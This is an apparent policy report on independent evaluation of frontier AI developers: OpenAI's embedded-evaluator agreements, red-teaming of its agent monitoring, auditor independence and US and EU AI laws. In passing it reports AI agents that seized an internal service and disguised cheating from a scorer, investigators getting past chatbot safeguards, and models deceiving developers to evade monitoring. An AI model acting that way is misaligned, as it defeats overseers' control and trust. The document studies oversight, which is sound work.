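In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to the company's code, its internal documents, and the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' work the monitoring system covered, and to learn whether an agent could in principle disable or evade it. They found gaps in the coverage. OpenAI says it has closed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked.

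The evaluators had escorts and used OpenAI computers that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The agreement did not let the evaluators disclose what OpenAI had removed, so the public cannot tell how much is missing.

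METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents inside four developers. It could state whether the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, as it later did for the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The November agreements

Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman then made the same promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

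| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and earlier versions, code, training data, records of rewards and suspicious behaviour | Two public reports | Only agreed models, periods and questions; only staff OpenAI has approved |
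| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training and help correct bad behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some lessons | Few public details of the terms |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including any that OpenAI missed | Samples of earlier versions, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | After OpenAI has removed confidential material | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope |
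| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents, and some researchers | After OpenAI has removed confidential material, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Will not study how results affect release decisions until a planned second assessment in 2027 |

METR can decide what to investigate within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

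Apollo's right to publish is the clearest improvement. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing, and made the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms confidential. Under the new agreement, OpenAI cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to discuss these gaps as an essential part of the pilot.

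OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also limit the evidence that Apollo publishes. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that this could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

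The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

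Suppose five of a company's 1,000 technical staff know about a problem. Evaluators who interview a dozen people chosen at random have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chooses the dozen, the chance could be zero. The evaluators are much more likely to learn of the problem if those five can approach them in confidence, but the agreement makes that difficult.

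Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might have been the quickest way to learn what staff thought of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

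OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, all of whom have since criticised the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to Mowshowitz, the company ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. Whether or not the firings were justified, other staff may now be more cautious with visiting evaluators.

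The critics are right that the evaluators will have less access than an employee, who can ask a colleague a question without first getting permission. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further and doubts that the assessments are independent. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Even so, if Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will have more than 15 times as many hours as the two reviewers had in the summer.

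### Anthropic and Google

METR's work has covered more of Anthropic's own claims than of OpenAI's. In early 2026, months before the similar exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) said in March that Anthropic received a 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

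METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For the February 2026 edition, METR saw non-public material on the automation of AI research, then announced that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions in Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model. A company takes a risk when it lets outsiders publish such a verdict, and METR was free to review later reports as well. Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators goes further than these reviews, because an evaluator with an employee's access would not have to rely on a document the company had prepared.

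Google took part in METR's spring pilot and, like the other three companies, let METR read its internal models' raw reasoning. METR's published list of its work, which runs to early November, includes three-week stays at Anthropic and OpenAI but none at Google. A month-long pilot covering four companies allows less time to study each one than a three-week stay does. Other organisations may have had more access at Google than METR did.

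### Testing without permission

Some evaluators test models without asking the developers for access. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and it published the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the office chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

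The safeguards on all four chatbots responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They withheld their methods and did not say which chatbot gave which answers.

The tests show that skilled people could get past the safeguards on products then on sale, but not how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Anthropic objected that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between chatbots. The office agreed. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. The office replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That does not settle how much the chatbots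 added to what the investigators could have found without them.

The investigators had the least access of any evaluators described here, but no company chose their questions or edited their report. OpenAI could not have stopped them from finding a weakness in its public product, though they had no way to find a problem in its training records. An accountability system needs both independent testing of public products and examination of internal records.

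An academic who ran similar tests might lose her account or face a lawsuit, because developers' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get past safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this discourages useful research and calls on developers to offer two protections. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension so that they could finish their studies.

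A company's promise not to sue researchers binds only that company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges and another affected business could still sue. Researchers would be safer if the law protected them. The promise also gives them no access beyond what they already have.

The harder problem is telling a researcher from an attacker posing as one, since both may send the same requests. Companies already run programmes that give chosen researchers special access, but they may favour researchers who are friendly to them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers instead, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account they suspend. Researchers could also register their plans with an independent body before they begin, so that they have evidence of good faith if a company later mistakes them for attackers.

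## What keeps auditors independent and competent?

An auditor that sees every record it asks for can still write a lenient report. The company under examination usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the result. Even without bribery, the auditor may give the client the benefit of the doubt on a close question or skip a test that would cause a dispute.

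### When the client pays

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting, so partners who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have risked losing much more than the audit fee. Enron had kept large debts off its books, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost completely shut down.

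Other accounting firms might have learned from this that leniency is dangerous. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that the threat has since weakened, because governments do not want to destroy another large firm and leave even fewer of them. He cites the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of only $745,000.

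Credit rating agencies made the same mistake on a larger scale. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate how safe they were. A bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the American government's inquiry into the crash, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Scholl points out that the penalties for the agencies came about a decade late and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused to give banks the ratings they wanted would have lost customers at once.

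An audit can be reliable even when the client pays for it. According to an essay in The Korea Times by James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Manufacturers have long paid for its tests, but insurers wanted the tests to be accurate because they paid for fire damage. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage securities, since much of the harm from a bad audit would fall on people who neither chose the auditor nor relied on the report.

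### An experiment with factory inspectors

The best experiment on a remedy took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year study of 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

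Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineers then visited some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

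Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Accurate reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could already punish serious offenders and now knew who they were.

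The researchers introduced several changes together, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. A chimney is also much easier to re-check than an AI company. Two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's staff take warnings seriously. Re-checks would suit the more mechanical parts of an AI audit, such as the 3,000 trials of a safeguard, which a second team could repeat on the same version of the model.

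### The price of a strict report

Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a strict report would make the developer leave, the auditor would lose $10 million in fees by writing one. Suppose too that a regulator re-checks one report in ten and always recognises a lenient one. A lenient report then has a 10% chance of being caught, so getting caught would have to cost the auditor more than $100 million to make leniency unprofitable.

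Few AI auditors have that much to lose. A fine bigger than an auditor's wealth would bankrupt it, but would deter it no more than a fine equal to its wealth. The regulator could also take away the auditor's licence, but losing all its contracts would cost the auditor over $100 million only if it had more than ten of this size. An auditor is unlikely to have that many, because the AI Safety Index graded only nine companies and one auditor probably wouldn't work for all of them.

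The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | Over $100 million |
| The regulator re-checks half of all reports | Over $20 million |
| Re-checks recognise only half of lenient reports | Over $200 million |
| The auditor counts only its profit, which is 20 per cent of its fees | Over $20 million |
| The auditor is lenient every year, and each report has a separate one-in-ten chance of a re-check | Over about $24 million |
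| The developer can neither choose the auditor nor end the contract | Close to zero |

The calculation also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest even when nobody is checking. A developer might hesitate to dismiss a strict auditor because it would look bad, and other clients might hire the auditor for its strictness. But leniency can be hard to prove, because an auditor who leaves out an awkward test can call it a matter of judgement, perhaps truthfully. The partner who signs the report may also have different interests from the firm, because the partner's career could depend on one client.

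The last row of the table helps explain the result in Gujarat. Once a factory could no longer hire or fire its auditor, the auditor had little to gain by pleasing it, so modest re-checks and bonuses were enough.

### Watching the auditors

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit companies listed on American stock markets. The board sets auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. It is funded mostly by fees on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the accounting firms it oversees.

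Inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits. In 2024 the board reported that in 46 per cent of the audits it had inspected the year before, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The board deliberately picks many audits that it considers risky, so the rate across all audits may be lower, and a company's accounts can be correct even when its auditor gathered too little evidence. Still, the figure is high for a profession that had been supervised for two decades.

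The board itself failed to keep its inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Re-checking one report in ten deters much less if the auditor knows which one will be checked.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it, and one who recently worked there may be reviewing her own decisions. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Similar rules are harder to apply in frontier AI, because many of the people who understand how developers train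 their models learned this by working for one. A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors, while a short one might do little to protect independence.

A state agency could instead assign auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A panel that advised California's governor recommended in November 2026 that the state consider this, according to CalMatters. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for auditors' fees, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

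Assigning auditors to developers also has drawbacks. Officials could choose an auditor who does not understand the technology, or favour one for political reasons. A developer would also have to share its secrets with an organisation it might not trust. If the auditor changed every year, each new team would spend months learning how the company works. A single term of three or four years that the developer could not shorten or renew would avoid much of this repeated learning.

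### Private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators. Governments would set the outcome they want, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and the private regulators would write the detailed rules and supervise developers to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's target, and a regulator whose clients kept missing it could lose its licence.

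Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods quickly, while elected governments still decided how much risk to accept. But the government must be able to measure the outcome. It can count car crashes, but it can't judge a private regulator by the number of AI catastrophes among its clients when there have been none, so a careless regulator could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong.

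Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a voluntary version. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes licensed organisations that compete to check AI systems against standards set by a separate body. Developers who opt in get a sign of trustworthiness and more certainty about their legal position. Scholl notes that Fathom's version omits the power that Hadfield and Clark give regulators to penalise their clients. A verifier could then punish a developer only by withholding approval, and might lose its fee by doing so.

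### California's two laws

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. AB 1405 sets basic rules for auditors. SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, lets auditors apply for a higher status as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out sooner than the laws required.

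| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who audits the controls a company needs in order to comply with California law on its AI | Auditors who want to become IVOs |
| What they must do | Register, follow independence rules and keep audit records for at least 10 years | Meet the state's criteria on expertise and independence, then report every year on their methods, governance and relevant funding |
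| Deadline in the law | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline after the governor's order | Registry during 2027 | Criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| Sanction | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of IVO status |

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. A review of whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably count, but a test of how well a model answers questions about viruses might not. Some of the best-known evaluators could therefore do much of their current work without registering.

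The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids an audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in what they are auditing. Each report must list gaps in the evidence and anything in scope that the auditors did not assess. The law also protects auditors' employees who report violations.

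The law leaves the central conflict in place, however, because reasonable pay for an audit does not by itself count as a prohibited interest. Lawmakers also weakened the rule on changing jobs. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

AB 1405 also doesn't require routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may investigate when somebody reports a violation, but it must let the auditor fix or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the registry. A lenient report suits both the auditor and the client, so neither is likely to complain. Accountants can follow their profession's rules in place of some of the new ones, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about accountants.

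SB 813 lets a developer pay an IVO at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a favourable report, though it can still choose another IVO next time. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consult working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies being examined will help shape the criteria for their examiners. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author.

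Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but SB 813 offers a possible advantage in court to those that do. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the first version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Dropping this presumption made a lenient auditor's certificate less valuable, but it also gave developers less reason to seek an audit.

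### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Freedman has argued for private verification since before the present laws existed. In *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, he urged the states to act because he thought federal legislation was unrealistic. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for private verification again in Fortune after the summer's hacking incidents, which they said the public knew about only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. That is not quite right, since Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems first, but they are right that no independent institution could have discovered what companies did not disclose.

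In an article that Scholl quotes, Freedman wrote that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. Officials would decide how much risk to accept, and experts would check whether a system met the standard. Scholl calls this fanciful, pointing out that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

Scholl's main objection is that developers want quick and cheap approval, so a verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose business to one that does not. In many markets, buyers counter this pressure by demanding safe products. People buying a building, for example, don't want one that may burn down. Scholl doubts that AI buyers will reliably do the same, since much of the danger falls on other people and some customers may even prefer a lightly checked product. Because Fathom's system is voluntary, developers could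 also avoid a strict verifier by skipping verification altogether.

Defenders of the system can answer that the government sets the minimum standard and can revoke a bad verifier's licence. These powers help only if somebody re-checks the verifiers' work, and government recognition did not keep credit rating agencies strict. A large customer or an insurer might also insist on a strict verifier, as insurers did with electrical goods, but it would mainly be protecting itself.

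Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, as people proposed for the rating agencies, but argues that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. This seems too pessimistic, because verifiers could still compete to satisfy the state. The auditors in Gujarat did not compete for the factories' approval, but they earned more for accurate readings. A state could similarly give more work to verifiers whose findings survived re-checks or who found faults that others had missed. Scholl's argument is persuasive against letting developers choose their own verifiers, as SB 813 does.

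Compulsory audits do not remove the problem either. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. That can make it harder for assessors to persuade companies to make deeper changes.

### Too few people who can do the work

An independent auditor is of little use if it cannot understand what it audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. The letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), also complained of missing standards and too few resources for complex audits. These groups had an interest in delay, but Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, also found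 that no full audit of a frontier developer had yet taken place.

According to the Malackowskis, large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules, but not how to judge a frontier model. Specialist evaluators can test the model but have less experience of formal compliance work, and many have research ties with the developers. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the Malackowskis complain that the law requires auditors to be competent but creates no licence or disciplinary body for them. Their company could profit from a new auditing profession, but the gap they describe is real.

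Even a well-trained auditor can cover only part of the subject. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues want assessment teams to include experts on privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and to study the incentives inside the company. Few organisations employ all these experts, so several organisations might have to work together. Developers can usually pay such experts more than an auditor can.

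BSA, a software industry group, argued that California should decide where independent verification is needed before regulating the organisations that provide it. It worried that the state would favour particular methods before the field was ready. The Malackowskis draw a different lesson from American securities law, which built a profession around checking company accounts. Both arguments are reasonable. Auditors will not hire and train people for work that may never come, but if audits are required before auditors are ready, they will be rushed and done by whoever is available. Starting with smaller audits and publishing a date for stricter ones would give auditors a reason to expand.

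Regulation can also reduce the supply of auditors. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If that cost were the same and only 20 auditors registered, fees would have to be $250,000 to $500,000 per auditor each year to cover it in full. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so a small auditor might spend most of its income from one audit on registration. The state will probably have to subsidise the registry until there are more auditors.

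### Evaluators who want to be invited back

METR charged nothing for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But even evaluators that don't depend on fees need developers to give them access, and a developer can refuse access as easily as it can cancel a contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California lawmaker who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

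Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. METR had already acknowledged this pressure in its Hugging Face report. These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a report, but readers still can't tell what a less cautious evaluator would have written.

Evaluators have published findings unwelcome to developers, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That counts against the charge that evaluators simply write what developers want. But Anthropic chose to tolerate the criticism, and another company might not.

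In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and address their conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Admitting several groups would make it harder to silence criticism by dropping one, though a developer could still choose the friendliest groups. Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality, which could expose a lenient evaluator even if the developer was satisfied.

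Most of these measures still rely on the developer's consent. A developer would have much less power to punish an evaluator for a critical report if a law, or a contract the developer could not cancel, required it to keep giving that evaluator access for a fixed period.

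## What does the law require today?

No frontier AI law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California's new rules for auditors apply only if a developer chooses to have an audit.

The European Union has the strongest law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. In the United States, California's SB 53 is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require audits and testing, but none had become law by November, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

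| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since 2 August 2025, Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted, begins 1 January 2027 | Enacted, begins 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue last year exceeded $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
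| What they must publish | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California, but the framework must be detailed | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| What they must report, and how fast | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
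| Independent check | The Commission can test models; the code calls for outside evaluators | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The details for Illinois come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the signed act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the same starting dates.

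### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies that release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

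Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect the whole European market. Developers of models that pose this risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

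These duties are general, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. A company may sign the code or try to convince the Commission that another approach works as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because the developer has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

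Under the code, both the developer's own staff and independent outsiders should test the model. A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could be important while so few people can do the testing.

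After release, signatories should give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

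Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, request access to source code, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. No American state has comparable powers over frontier models.

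The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether the Act covers a model like the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

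### "Trust but verify"

Before California enacted SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", which SB 53 follows.

In their guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues explain the law as a response to a dilemma about evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can use to check their claims and write better rules later.

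A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders were involved. It must also, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the authorities, and the law forbids the company from punishing them for it. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it.

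SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because companies write most of what the state receives. The law does not create inspectors or let officials order tests, although the attorney general can investigate suspected violations, as with other state laws. A company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that it used none.

Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They think California needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

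SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, which voluntary frameworks never did, but the company can still rewrite them. After a material change, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The law required an explanation for a change like that, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the promise. A developer that removed an inconvenient threshold, as xAI did in 2025, would also have to give a reason but would not need the state's approval.

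### What counts as an incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The theft of even a developer's most dangerous model would not meet the definition until someone was hurt.

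The remaining category applies, even if no harm results, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

Whether the attack on Hugging Face falls under this definition depends on how the wording is read. SB 53 was in force in July 2026, but the published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. That category may fit because METR found that the agents aimed to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, and because OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that deceiving a scorer is not the same as subverting the company's controls, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The access to Medicare statistics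 in June would be even harder to fit into the definition.

If the category did apply, the deadline would determine whether OpenAI had to report before or after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service. New York's rule, which was not yet in force, gives developers 72 hours to report once they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI knew enough on 5 July, its report would have been due under that rule on 8 July, three days before the attack began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

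An early report helps the public only if an official reads it and acts. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, because the reports may contain trade secrets or help attackers. The states will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature passed its own law in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's. She signed those amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

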